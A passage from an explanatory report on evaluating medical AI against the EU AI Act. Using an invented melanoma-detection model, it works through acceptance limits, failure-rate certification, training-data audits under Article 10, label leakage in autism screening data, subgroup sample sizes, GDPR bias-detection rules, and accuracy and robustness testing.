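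Bellibatlu and colleagues applied the gates to prediction models trained on seven datasets, one of them synthetic. On records of 99,492 hospital stays by people with diabetes, changes in how the data were recorded altered only 0.04% of decisions. But AUC differed by 0.262 between patient groups, and moving the cut-off changed up to 49.1% of decisions. No model passed the Inclusivity or Sensitivity gate on any dataset, though some results were inconclusive.

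Such uniform results may be due to the limits as much as the models. The Sensitivity gate moves the cut-off from 0.10 to 0.90, much further than a clinic normally would. On the synthetic data, moving it by 0.05 in either direction changed at most 2% of decisions. The synthetic model also failed Reliability at the 5% limit but would have passed at 7.5%. Bellibatlu and colleagues say they took the defaults from published conventions, have not calibrated them against patient outcomes, and expect users to adjust them.

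The hospital should not copy these defaults. Suppose that blurring changed 80 of the model's 2,000 decisions. The model would pass the Reliability gate, because that is 4%, and the upper end of the interval is just under 5%. But if all 80 were melanomas that the model had previously flagged, sensitivity would have fallen from 92% to 52%. This case is extreme, but it shows why the hospital's limit for degraded images applies to sensitivity rather than to the share of decisions that change.

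RISED's Inclusivity gate limits the gap between groups, which the hospital's subgroup limit does not. The hospital only sets a minimum for each group, so a model that found 99% of melanomas in one group and 88% in another could meet it. A team concerned about discrimination should consider setting both limits.

### Certifying a failure rate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) separates the choice of a limit from the test. An authority first fixes δ, the highest acceptable probability of failure, and ε, the range of input changes that the system must tolerate. The developer then tests the system without looking inside it and calculates an upper bound on its true failure rate. The system receives a certificate only if this bound is no higher than δ.

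The bound uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics. In its simplest form, for n independent test cases, the following holds with a probability of at least 1 − α:

true failure rate ≤ observed failure rate + √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

The invented model missed 16 of 200 melanomas, an observed failure rate of 8%. With α = 0.025, which matches one end of a 95% interval, Hoeffding's bound adds a margin of 9.6 percentage points, so the upper bound on the miss rate is 17.6%. The interval used earlier in the example has an upper end of 13%. A sensitivity limit of 85% allows 15% of melanomas to be missed, so the same data meet the limit with the earlier interval but leave it "not shown" with Hoeffding's bound. The hospital therefore has to fix its statistical method in advance, along with the limit. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's bound is conservative and may keep out systems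 that are safe enough.

Their case study applies aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours to an automatic braking system. If the limit were one failure per billion test cases, the formula would require more than two quintillion (2 × 10¹⁸) cases with no failures to reach 99% confidence. They describe the case study as a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate for the system.

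The framework also divides the total risk among the conditions that a system will meet. Each condition has a weight w for how often it occurs and a failure rate p, and the weighted sum must stay within δ:

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ ≤ δ

Suppose a fifth of photographs are blurred, and a model misses 12% of melanomas in sharp photographs and 25% in blurred ones. Its overall miss rate is 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 25% = 14.6%, which is within a limit of 15%. This overall rate doesn't show that sensitivity is 13 points lower on blurred photographs, so the hospital still needs its separate limit for them.

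A more basic obstacle to using the method in medicine is that it starts from images the model classifies correctly and estimates how often small changes would make it wrong. It would therefore leave out the 16 melanomas that the model missed from the outset. The certificate could help with the blurred-photograph hazard but would not show that the model finds enough melanomas.

### Who decides what is acceptable

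RISED uses conventional limits, and Levy and Perl leave the choice of limits to an authority. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, argue that an acceptance limit is a value judgement, because it states how much harm is tolerable. In their melanoma detection example, a model that replaces dermatologists' yearly checks of high-risk patients would have to perform better than dermatologists, while one that supports GPs seeing the general population might not need to perform as well. If the model is compared with doctors, someone must still choose between the average doctor and the best one. A team could instead weight each type of error, but this assumes that a patient's death can be traded against the efficiency of the health service, which is ethically controversial.

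The hospital's limits imply such a trade. In a set of 2,000 like the hospital's, a model with exactly 85% sensitivity and 75% specificity would miss 30 melanomas and flag 450 harmless lesions. Statistics can show whether a model is likely to stay within those numbers, but not whether 30 missed melanomas are too many.

Levy and Perl agree that the choice of δ is a value judgement, and compare it to a speed limit, which allows some accidents in exchange for mobility. They want developers to state δ because a developer who gives no number has still accepted some rate of failure, but nobody else can see or contest it. Paul and Nandy set their robustness limit at the provider's documented baseline minus a tolerated loss, but never below the state-of-the-art minimum. With a claimed sensitivity of 92%, a tolerated loss of 5 percentage points and a minimum of 85%, the limit would be 87%. The minimum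 prevents a provider from getting a lenient limit by claiming a low baseline. Someone still has to use judgement to choose the minimum, but that judgement can be audited.

This reply is persuasive because a patients' group can object more easily to a limit of 15 missed melanomas in every 100 than to the word "appropriate". But it depends on people outside the team seeing the limit while it can still change. Levy and Perl want authorities to set limits after public deliberation and say that the task cannot be left to self-certification. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) reviewed official documents and found that providers and deploying bodies still make important choices about limits themselves, so the hospital that built the model also sets the limits for testing it.

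Official limits would not necessarily solve this. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think uniform thresholds cannot work across such different uses, and they are probably right about medicine. A limit for one intended purpose, such as GP referral of skin lesions, is easier to defend than one for medical AI as a whole.

Until such limits exist, the hospital can at least keep the developers from setting limits alone. GPs, dermatologists and patients should take part, and the record should show who chose each limit and when, what they compared it with, and who disagreed. For the 85% limit, the most important comparison is the share of melanomas that GPs already refer without the model. If that share is 90%, a model that finds 85% could make care worse whenever GPs defer to it, and the hospital should raise the limit before testing.

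## Data governance: auditing the training and test data

A sensitivity of 92% means little if the test photographs don't resemble the ones GPs will take, or if some are labelled with the wrong diagnosis. Article 10 of the AI Act addresses both problems. Its text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, covers training, validation and test data, or only test data if the system involves no training.

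Clinicians often use "validation" for what the Act calls testing. *Will the EU AI Act help to mitigate dataset bias* (Niemiec, Davis and Hauglid, 2026) sets out the Act's definitions. Developers use training data to fit the model, validation data to tune the learning process, and testing data for an independent evaluation before release. The 2,000 lesions in the invented skin-lesion example are testing data, so they must not have influenced the model.

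### Article 10 as an audit protocol

Most clauses of Article 10 give an auditor something to count or compare. The last row of the table comes from the Act's definition of testing data.

| Clause | What to count or compare | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 10(2)(a), design choices | Inputs and outputs, against the intended purpose | Design log with reasons |
| 10(2)(b), origin and original purpose | Photographs with a known source, date, camera and reason for collection | Source register |
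| 10(2)(c), labelling and preparation | Labellers per image, their agreement, images removed at each step | Labelling protocol and exclusion chart |
| 10(2)(d), assumptions | What each field stands for, and how often a check confirms it | List of assumptions with checks |
| 10(2)(e) and (h), quantity and gaps | Melanomas per subgroup, against the number needed | Gap list with remedies |
| 10(2)(f) and (g), bias | Differences between groups in numbers, label errors and missing values | Bias report with measures taken |
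| 10(3), relevant and representative | Age, sex, skin type and body site, against the intended patients | Comparison table |
| 10(3), errors and completeness | Errors in a relabelled sample, missing values per field | Error and missing-data report |
| 10(4), setting | Photographs that GPs took in ordinary practices | Description of the setting |
| 3(32), independent testing | Patients who appear in more than one dataset | List of patient codes per dataset |

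Assumptions about what a label means are easy to overlook. Biopsies confirm most melanoma diagnoses, but doctors seldom biopsy a lesion that looks harmless, so a "benign" label may only mean that no doctor suspected melanoma. The hospital can check these labels by counting how many patients with a "benign" label and no biopsy were later diagnosed with melanoma at the same site.

The Act requires the data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible", so the hospital has to choose an acceptable error rate. It can then have experts relabel a random sample. If they relabel 300 photographs and find no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%.

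Article 10(4) lists four aspects of the setting without defining them: geographical, contextual, behavioural and functional. For the skin-lesion model, these can reasonably be read as the region's patients, general practice rather than a specialist clinic, how GPs choose and photograph lesions, and the phones they use. The context matters a great deal because melanomas make up 10% of the test lesions but a much smaller share of the lesions GPs see. If 1% of lesions in practice were melanomas, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the share of flagged lesions that are melanomas would fall from about one in three to about one in 23.

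The Act's clause on bias singles out systems whose outputs influence their future inputs. If GPs refer only the lesions that the model flags, biopsies will come almost entirely from flagged lesions, and the melanomas that the model cleared will enter the next training set as benign or not at all. The hospital can limit this by following up a random sample of cleared lesions.

### METRIC and Metric Hub

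The METRIC framework gives auditors a more detailed list of what to examine. It divides the quality of medical data into 26 dimensions in five clusters: measurement process, timeliness, representativeness, informativeness and consistency. It does not include ways to measure them. *Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026) provides 60 metrics for the 14 dimensions that are mostly quantitative, with a card for each metric giving its formula, uses and pitfalls. Decision trees help users choose among the metrics, with questions such as how many people labelled the data. The other 12 dimensions, such as the credibility of the source, still need judgement.

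The simplest metric is completeness, where M is the number of missing values and T the total number of values:

completeness = 1 − M / T

Suppose the hospital has 10,000 training photographs with eight recorded fields each, and 4,000 of the 80,000 values are missing. Overall completeness is 95%. But if all the missing values are skin types, the hospital doesn't know the skin type for 40% of its photographs and can't properly examine the data for bias. It should therefore calculate completeness for each field that matters to the intended purpose.

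Cohen's kappa measures how far two labellers agree beyond chance. Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Suppose two dermatologists independently label 500 photographs. Both call 40 of them melanoma and 430 benign, and they disagree on the other 30, with each calling 15 of those melanoma. They agree on 94% of the photographs, but because most lesions are benign, chance alone would produce 80% agreement, and kappa is only 0.69. Becker and colleagues warn that kappa is unstable when one class dominates, and advise reporting other measures with it. Here, it would be useful to report that the dermatologists agreed on only 40 of the 70 lesions that at least one of them called melanoma.

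Hill numbers measure variety. In one common form, with p₁ to pₖ as the shares of each group, the formula is:

Hill number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

The measure gives 2 for two groups of equal size and 1 for a single group. In the hospital's test set, 20 of the 200 melanomas come from patients with dark skin, which gives 1.22. The test set is meant to match the intended patients, who may not divide equally, so a value below 2 isn't necessarily a fault. Becker and colleagues recommend using the target population as the reference for variety.

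They tried the method on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,837 heart recordings from 18,885 patients. They used the decision trees to choose 16 metrics, then computed them for the full dataset and three deliberately distorted subsets. In a subset with 4,000 men and 1,000 women, the Hill number for sex fell from 2.00 to 1.47. In a subset with few healthy patients, the ratio of the largest to the smallest diagnostic class rose from 3.59 to 8.77. The metrics detected these distortions, but the test was easy because the researchers knew what to look for.

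The results for the full dataset also show why an auditor has to interpret the numbers. Ages spanned 298 years because the dataset's makers had replaced the ages of the oldest patients with 300 to protect their privacy. The metric for duplicates detected none, but there are more recordings than patients, so some people appear more than once. A developer who split such data at random by recording could test the model on people whose other recordings were in the training data. Becker and colleagues could not measure label noise because too many recordings had only one labeller. In a voluntary evaluation, that sub-requirement would be "not shown".

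Metric Hub sets no acceptance thresholds. Becker and colleagues doubt that fixed thresholds could suit all uses, and say researchers first need to study how each dimension affects a model's performance. They also caution against judging data by a model's performance, because a model can score well on test data that don't reflect real use.

### Venus and STANDING Together

Computed metrics don't show whether a dataset's makers explained its origin and purpose. *Datasheets for Datasets*, a well-known documentation framework, covers this with 57 questions. In *The Venus score for the assessment of the quality and trustworthiness*, Chicco, Fabris and Jurman (2025) consider this too many for most data curators and propose a score based on ten questions, drawn from the datasheets, the AI Act and the usability score on Kaggle, a data-sharing platform. They adapted the topics to medicine, for example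 by including the devices that collected the data and attributes such as genetic ancestry. They used a set of weights to turn the answers into a number and tried the score on 12 datasets of six types.

By their reconstruction, about 41% of Kaggle's score depends on items such as a subtitle, tags and a cover image, which have little to do with trustworthiness. Venus drops these items, but good answers on some questions can still offset a serious fault on another, as in any weighted total. The hospital could use Venus to screen public datasets before downloading them, and should keep the ten answers as well as the total.

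An international group published the STANDING Together recommendations on diversity in health data in 2024, after consulting experts and members of the public. Of the 29 recommendations, 18 are for those who document datasets and 11 for those who use them. Documentation should explain who is in the data, how the curators defined the groups, who is missing and why, and which biases are known. Users should identify in advance the groups at risk of harm in their application, check how well the data represent them, and report the limitations that remain. For the hospital, this means naming patients with dark skin as a group of interest before the test. The recommendations do not set a minimum number of patients per group.

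### Label leakage in autism screening data

A dataset can be complete, diverse and well documented and still be useless for testing a model. In *Label leakage unmasked*, Ben Ammar and Karamti (2026) audited two public autism screening datasets on which earlier studies had reported accuracies above 95%. Each record holds ten questionnaire answers, a total score, some personal details and a label for autistic traits. They found label leakage, meaning that the model's inputs contained the information that had determined the label.

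In the toddler dataset, all 728 children who scored above 3 have a positive label and all 326 others have a negative one, so the score alone determines the label. The score only partly determines the label in the second dataset, which covers older children and adults. All 1,804 people with a positive label scored at least 6, but so did 1,076 people with a negative label.

Ben Ammar and Karamti merged the datasets into 7,129 records and trained models on different sets of inputs. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

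| Inputs | Records | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Score, answers and personal details | Merged | 1.000 |
| Answers and personal details | Merged | 0.946 |
| Personal details only | Merged | 0.766 |
| Personal details only | Toddlers | 0.615 |
| Personal details only | Older children and adults | 0.733 |
| Personal details without age | Merged | 0.536 |

Even the AUC of 0.766 is inflated. About 69% of the toddlers had a positive label, compared with about 30% of the older group, so a model could do fairly well by using age to guess which dataset a record came from. When Ben Ammar and Karamti analysed each dataset separately, that shortcut disappeared and the AUC fell.

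The fall from 1.000 to 0.766 does not measure how well a sound model would perform, because the audit removed all the questionnaire answers, and those answers might help to predict a clinician's diagnosis. Neither dataset includes a clinician's diagnosis, so nobody can test this with these data. A voluntary evaluation would therefore record the models' accuracy at detecting autism as "not shown".

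The skin-lesion model could have the same fault. If most of the melanoma photographs came from the hospital's archive and most of the benign ones from GP practices with different cameras, the model could learn to recognise the camera. To check for this, the hospital can train a simple model to predict the diagnosis from the source, camera and date alone. If its AUC is well above 0.5, these details help predict the diagnosis, and the hospital should test the skin-lesion model on melanomas and benign lesions from the same source.

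### How many melanomas the test set needs

Article 10(2)(e) requires an assessment of the quantity of data needed. For a proportion such as sensitivity, a standard formula gives the number of cases n, where p is the expected sensitivity and d the margin of error at 95% confidence:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

The hospital needs about 139 melanomas (1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05²) to estimate a sensitivity near 90% to within 5 percentage points. It needs that many in each subgroup where it wants the same precision. The test set has 200 melanomas, but only 20 are from patients with dark skin, which gives a margin of about 13 percentage points either way for that subgroup.

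A subgroup needs at least 22 melanomas before the model can meet the hospital's 85% limit. The subgroup of patients with dark skin has only 20, so the hospital knows before running the test that the model can't meet the limit for them.

Even 139 melanomas might not be enough. The interval that the hospital uses extends further below 90% than above it, so a model that found exactly 90% of melanomas would need to be tested on about 200 to meet the acceptance limit, twice as many as a model that found 92%. Because the precision formula and the acceptance limit can require different numbers of melanomas, the hospital should plan for the larger number.

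More photographs of the same lesions would not help, because seven pictures of each of the 20 melanomas still show only 20 melanomas. Enlarging the whole test set in the same proportions would be impractical, since it would take about 1,390 melanomas. The best remedy is to seek cases from other hospitals. Article 10(3) supports this by allowing datasets to meet the requirements in combination. The European Health Data Space may eventually help too, according to the recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

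The hospital could instead exclude patients with dark skin from the intended purpose. That would make the test set match the stated patients but would deny those excluded any benefit from the model. GPs might also use it on them anyway, which would count as foreseeable misuse under Article 9. If the hospital can't find more cases, it should enter the shortage in the gap list and record "not shown" for the subgroup.

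### Whether Article 10 will reduce bias

Article 10 requires "sufficiently representative" data but does not specify whether that refers to proportions or to numbers, so its users have to decide. In the skin-lesion example, a test set in which 10% of melanomas come from patients with dark skin might match the local population exactly and still include too few of these patients to show whether the model works for them.

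Niemiec and colleagues identify several such omissions. The Act requires providers to look for "bias" but does not define it. It does not list the characteristics, such as age or ethnicity, for judging whether data are representative, or explain which statistical properties are "appropriate". It also does not name any of the "appropriate" measures that providers must take against the biases they find.

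Niemiec and colleagues nevertheless expect Article 10 to help. It makes data quality an explicit duty, whereas device law addresses it only indirectly, through general safety and performance requirements. They think the clause on setting, though laborious, could make developers consider where bias might come from. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities will also have the power to inspect the datasets. Since the Act covers every sector, detailed rules on patient characteristics could have been too rigid and soon out of date, so they want harmonised standards to supply the detail.

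This legal argument includes no measurements of bias before and after. It argues convincingly for the value of an explicit duty, but the expected benefit depends heavily on standards that are late and inspections that have not begun. A voluntary evaluation has neither standards nor inspections to rely on, so evaluators have to supply the missing definitions themselves. For skin lesions, skin type is a better characteristic to record than ethnicity, because it describes what appears in the image, and people of the same ethnicity can differ widely in skin tone.

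### Using sensitive data to look for bias

To compare patients by skin type, the hospital has to know each patient's type. This information can reveal ethnic origin, and in a patient's record it is also health data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of both as special categories of data. The European Parliament and Council reason that finding and correcting bias is a substantial public interest because it protects people from discrimination, and that this interest can justify an exception.

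The exception is now in Article 4a. According to the National Law Review, the EU's two data protection bodies recommended in January 2026 that such processing should remain limited to what is strictly necessary. The final text, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, keeps that test and sets six conditions, which apply in addition to the GDPR:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective for the purpose.
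- Technical limits restrict re-use, and state-of-the-art measures, including pseudonymisation, protect privacy.
- Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
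- Its processing records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

Article 4a covers only detecting and correcting bias, so the hospital needs a separate legal basis for training the model on patients' photographs. Niemiec and colleagues point out that the GDPR offers other routes, such as the patient's explicit consent. Data protection law still applies in full to a research prototype that is exempt from the AI Act.

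The ban on sharing makes it harder to collect the missing melanoma photographs from other hospitals. One solution is to send the model to each partner hospital, which runs it on its own photographs and returns only the number of melanomas the model flagged and missed for each skin type. If the counts are small, the partners should check that nobody could identify a patient from them.

Niemiec and colleagues see a further conflict between the duty to delete sensitive data and the powers of inspection, because a notified body may want to check the data behind a bias analysis after the provider has had to delete them. They call for further work to reconcile the two, but the Omnibus did not do so. An outside reader of a voluntary evaluation faces the same problem. The hospital should therefore have someone within its own organisation who is independent of the developers repeat the analysis before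 the data are deleted. It can then keep the code, the anonymous counts per group, that person's signed result and the date of deletion.

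## Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: measuring performance and its failures

After auditing the data, the hospital can test its hypothetical skin-lesion model. Article 15 requires a system to have an appropriate and consistent level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and resilient against outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

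The article does not define accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that the Commission's request for technical standards uses "accuracy" to mean a system's ability to perform its intended task, rather than the usual statistical meaning, the share of correct answers. Providers choose their own metrics, but Annex IV requires them to justify the choice and to report accuracy separately for the groups of people the system is meant for.

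The meaning of "consistent performance" is just as open to interpretation. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) suggests that low variance in a metric over time could count as consistent, but some variation is unavoidable. Suppose the hospital repeats its test every quarter with 50 new melanomas. Even if the model's true sensitivity stays at 92%, the quarterly result will usually fall between 84% and 98%. The hospital therefore has to decide in advance how large a drop counts as a decline in performance.

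The standards that should supply such details are still drafts. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists the draft on accuracy and robustness. National standards bodies received the cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), for comment in May. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy standard to regulate procedure and leave the value judgements to providers.

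### Choosing the measures

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices behind any claim that a model is accurate enough: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and what limit to set. They illustrate the choice of metrics with an app whose makers claim 99.8% accuracy for melanoma. A program could roughly match that score in the general population by always answering "no melanoma". The hospital set its limit in its risk analysis.

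Sensitivity, specificity and the two predictive values are more informative. The hospital's test gave 184 true positives (TP, melanomas flagged), 16 false negatives (FN, melanomas missed), 1,440 true negatives (TN, benign lesions cleared) and 360 false positives (FP, benign lesions flagged). The last column of the table shows what the values would be if one lesion in a hundred were a melanoma and the model's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

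| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Test set (10% melanomas) | Practice (1% melanomas) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of melanomas that the model flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 92% | 92% |
| Specificity | Share of benign lesions that the model clears | TN / (TN + FP) | 80% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged lesions that are melanomas | TP / (TP + FP) | 34% | 4.4% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of cleared lesions that are benign | TN / (TN + FN) | 98.9% | 99.9% |

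The predictive values change because they depend on prevalence, the share of lesions that are melanomas. For the positive predictive value (PPV), the relationship is:

PPV = sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Out of 10,000 lesions in general practice, the model would flag 92 melanomas and 1,980 benign lesions, a positive predictive value of 4.4%. The negative predictive value of 99.9% is less impressive than it looks, since 99% of the lesions would be benign anyway. The hospital should state both values at the prevalence GPs will see.

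These four measures treat the model's output as a yes or no. Many models also produce a score between 0 and 1, and the GP may read a score of 0.5 as a 50% chance of melanoma. That reading is correct only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about half of the lesions with a score of 0.5 really are melanomas. A simple check compares totals:

calibration ratio = sum of all predicted probabilities / number of melanomas observed

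A ratio of 1 is ideal. If the scores for the 2,000 test lesions added up to 260, the ratio would be 260 / 200 = 1.3, and the model would overstate the risk by 30% on average. Overestimates for some lesions can cancel out underestimates for others, so the hospital should also compare predicted and observed risk within each band of scores.

Prevalence affects calibration too. Suppose the model is perfectly calibrated on the test set. If melanomas make up 10% of lesions in the test set but 1% in practice, and each type of lesion looks the same in both settings, the odds of melanoma are divided by 11. A score of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1 on the test set, but in practice the odds would be 1 to 11, a risk of about 8%. The hospital would have to recalibrate the scores before showing them to GPs.

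*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends that medical evaluations focus on discrimination, calibration and clinical utility. The AUC measures discrimination, which is how well the model's scores separate patients with the condition from those without it. Clinical utility is whether using the model leads to better decisions on average, and assessing it requires judging how bad each type of error is.

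### Balancing missed melanomas against false alarms

A developer can avoid reporting several numbers by combining them into one. A common choice is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Another is balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. We can see how such scores work by comparing the hospital's model with a hypothetical one that raises fewer false alarms but finds only 140 of the 200 melanomas.

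| | Hospital's model | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas missed | 16 | 60 |
| Benign lesions flagged | 360 | 60 |
| Overall accuracy | 81% | 94% |
| F1 score | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Balanced accuracy | 86% | 83% |

The rival model scores higher on overall accuracy and F1, although it misses almost four times as many cancers. The hospital's model scores higher on balanced accuracy. A developer who chose the metric after seeing these results could therefore rank either model first.

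Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that an outsider would find it hard to work out which priorities a combined score reflects, and that separate metrics give more detail. With separate metrics, the team still has to choose its priorities, because it must set a limit for each metric, as the hospital did in its risk analysis.

Net benefit, a common measure of clinical utility, makes the exchange rate explicit. Here n is the number of lesions and w is the weight of one false alarm relative to one melanoma found:

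net benefit = TP / n − w × FP / n

Suppose the hospital would accept 20 needless referrals to find one melanoma, so w is 1/20. On the test set, the model's net benefit is 184/2,000 − 360/(20 × 2,000) = 0.083. Referring every lesion would give 0.055 and referring none would give 0, so the model appears useful. If 1% of lesions were melanomas, though, its net benefit would be 0.0092 − 0.0099 = −0.0007, slightly worse than referring nobody, because the model would raise about 21.5 false alarms for each melanoma it found. If the hospital would accept 30 needless referrals per melanoma, the net benefit would be positive again.

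Referring nobody is not a realistic alternative, and the hospital would need to know how well GPs do unaided to make a fair comparison. But the calculation shows that a model can meet both of the hospital's limits and still be of doubtful use at the prevalence in general practice. An evaluator should check this before debating small differences in sensitivity, such as 91% versus 92%.

Existing products and prototypes often sacrifice specificity. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 review, describes the PROVE-AI study, in which researchers set the model's cut-off in advance to reach 95% sensitivity. The model achieved 96.8% sensitivity on 95 melanomas, but its specificity was only 37.4%. *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis* reports a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity between 20.7% and 32.5% for DermaSensor, which US regulators authorised for primary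 care doctors in 2024. Neither would come near the hospital's 75% minimum for specificity. The comparison is somewhat harsh because doctors had already judged the lesions in both studies suspicious, and such lesions are harder to identify as benign than the ordinary moles a GP also sees.

### What 200 melanomas can show

The third choice, how to measure, covers the test set and the treatment of uncertainty. The hospital uses 95% confidence intervals. If it repeated the test many times with new samples and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. For a proportion p measured on n cases, it uses the Wilson interval, with z = 1.96:

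[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The simpler formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for small samples and for proportions near 100%. If the model found ten out of ten melanomas, that formula would give an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies there is no uncertainty. The Wilson interval would run from 72% to 100%.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval | Limit for the lower end | Verdict |
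|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all patients | 184 of 200 (92%) | 87.4% to 95.0% | 85% | Met |
| Sensitivity, lighter skin | 169 of 180 (94%) | 89% to 97% | 85% | Met |
| Sensitivity, dark skin | 15 of 20 (75%) | 53% to 89% | 85% | Not shown |
| Specificity, all patients | 1,440 of 1,800 (80%) | 78% to 82% | 75% | Met |

The 20 melanomas in dark skin were too few for the model to meet the limit. A failure would also have been hard to show, because the model would have had to miss seven of them before the whole interval fell below 85%.

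The test does not settle whether sensitivity in dark skin reaches 85%, but it gives fairly good evidence that the model does worse there than in lighter skin. The measured gap is 19 percentage points, with an interval of 4 to 41 points calculated from the two Wilson intervals. The hospital should report this gap next to the "not shown" verdict, even though it set no limit for the gap, so that readers don't take the verdict to mean "probably fine".

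A real test set from Bogotá produced a weaker version of the same pattern. *Predictive Representativity* (2025) introduced a set of 165 skin lesion images, with each patient's skin type recorded, and used it to test classifiers associated with HAM10000. HAM10000 is a widely used collection of 10,015 images that has no ethnicity data and omits some lesion types common in darker skin. One classifier found 78.9% of malignant lesions in darker skin and 88.6% in lighter skin. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.095), but with so few images, that is weak evidence that the classifier works equally well for both groups. Precision (positive predictive value) was consistently lowest for darker skin.

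Dividing the test set into finer groups makes the shortage worse. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that a test set can have the right proportions of men and women and of each ethnic group but still have too few people in a combined group such as Black women.

The Wilson formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Two moles on the same patient share skin, camera and lighting, so they provide less information than two moles on different patients. Bootstrapping can account for this if the hospital draws whole patients instead of single lesions. The hospital builds thousands of new test sets by drawing patients at random from its own test set, with repeats allowed. It then calculates sensitivity in each and uses the range that contains the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Bootstrapping can't compensate for patients who are missing from the data, because every new test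 set comes from the original one.

### Testing at other hospitals

All of these intervals describe chance variation among patients like those in the test set. They don't cover how the model would perform at a hospital that uses other cameras, treats other patients or sees melanomas at an earlier stage. Finding that out requires external validation, which means running the unchanged model on data from elsewhere.

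*Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions* (Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in two Australian general practices that specialise in skin cancer. The GPs used a commercial device to photograph 373 lesions they suspected were melanomas, then removed them for laboratory examination. They requested the model's score only after the consultation, so it could not influence their decisions.

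The model had flagged 72 of the 114 melanomas that the laboratories confirmed, a sensitivity of 63.2%, and its specificity was 53.7%. American and European studies of the same device had reported sensitivities of 81.6% to 97.1% and specificities of 78.8% to 88.9%. Under the invented hospital's rule, the Australian result would count as "not met", because the Wilson interval for sensitivity runs from 54% to 71%.

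Miller and colleagues suspect that the training images did not suit Australian patients, but the manufacturer has published little about those images. The difficulty of the cases may also explain part of the result. Three quarters of the melanomas had not grown beyond the top layer of the skin, and none was more than a millimetre deep. Models tend to do better on thicker melanomas. But early melanomas are the most important ones for a referral tool to find, so a hospital in that region would have little reason to dismiss the result as unfair.

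*Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies that had assessed patients as they came to the clinic. Sensitivity for AI alone ranged from 16.4% to 100%, with a pooled value of 80.9%, close to the 78.6% for dermatologists. Because the range is so wide, the pooled value is a poor guide to how a model will perform at a particular hospital. Nine of the 11 studies in the review had preselected patients with suspicious or pigmented lesions, which Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues think probably inflated sensitivity and lowered specificity compared with routine practice.

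External tests can also reveal different kinds of failure. *NeuroPlast*, a 2026 paper on medical image classifiers, reports two. A skin model trained on images from Vienna was already poor on its own dataset, where it detected 45.2% of melanomas, and it detected only 18.6% in images from Barcelona. A chest X-ray model trained on children in Guangzhou still detected 99.4% of pneumonia cases in images from Qatar and Bangladesh, but its specificity was only 59.4%. Its AUC remained high at 0.949, so it still ranked the images well, but its cut-off was wrong for the new setting. A team could probably fix the X-ray model by choosing a new cut-off on local data. The skin model's problem looks more serious, although a team would need its AUC to tell how much a new cut-off could help.

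The hospital should therefore ask partner hospitals to run the model with the same cut-off and the same limits. It should report each site's results separately, because the model can fail at one site even when its average performance is good. Any partner that adjusts the cut-off needs to test the adjusted model on new cases.

### Robustness of what, and to what

External validation is one kind of robustness test. According to *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a precise claim about robustness specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes it must withstand ("robustness to what"). The hospital's limit for degraded photographs covers both, because it allows sensitivity to fall by no more than 5 percentage points when a photograph is blurred or badly lit.

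Four kinds of change matter most for the skin-lesion model.

| Change | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | The patients, cameras or settings differ from those in the training data | Run the unchanged model on data from other hospitals and newer phones |
| Natural perturbation | Ordinary conditions degrade an input, e.g., blur or poor light | Compare good and degraded photographs of the same lesions |
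| Adversarial input | Someone alters an input on purpose to make the model err | Have a security specialist alter test images within an agreed limit and measure sensitivity again |
| Feedback loop | The model's outputs influence the data it later learns from | Retrain a copy on labels that its own decisions have distorted and test it on untouched data |

For the blur test, the hospital blurs its photographs of the 200 melanomas. The model now misses 18 melanomas that it had flagged and flags 2 that it had missed. It finds 168 instead of 184, so sensitivity falls from 92% to 84%, or 8 points. Because both results come from the same lesions, the interval depends only on the cases that changed. With b melanomas lost, c gained and n in total:

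fall = (b − c) / n

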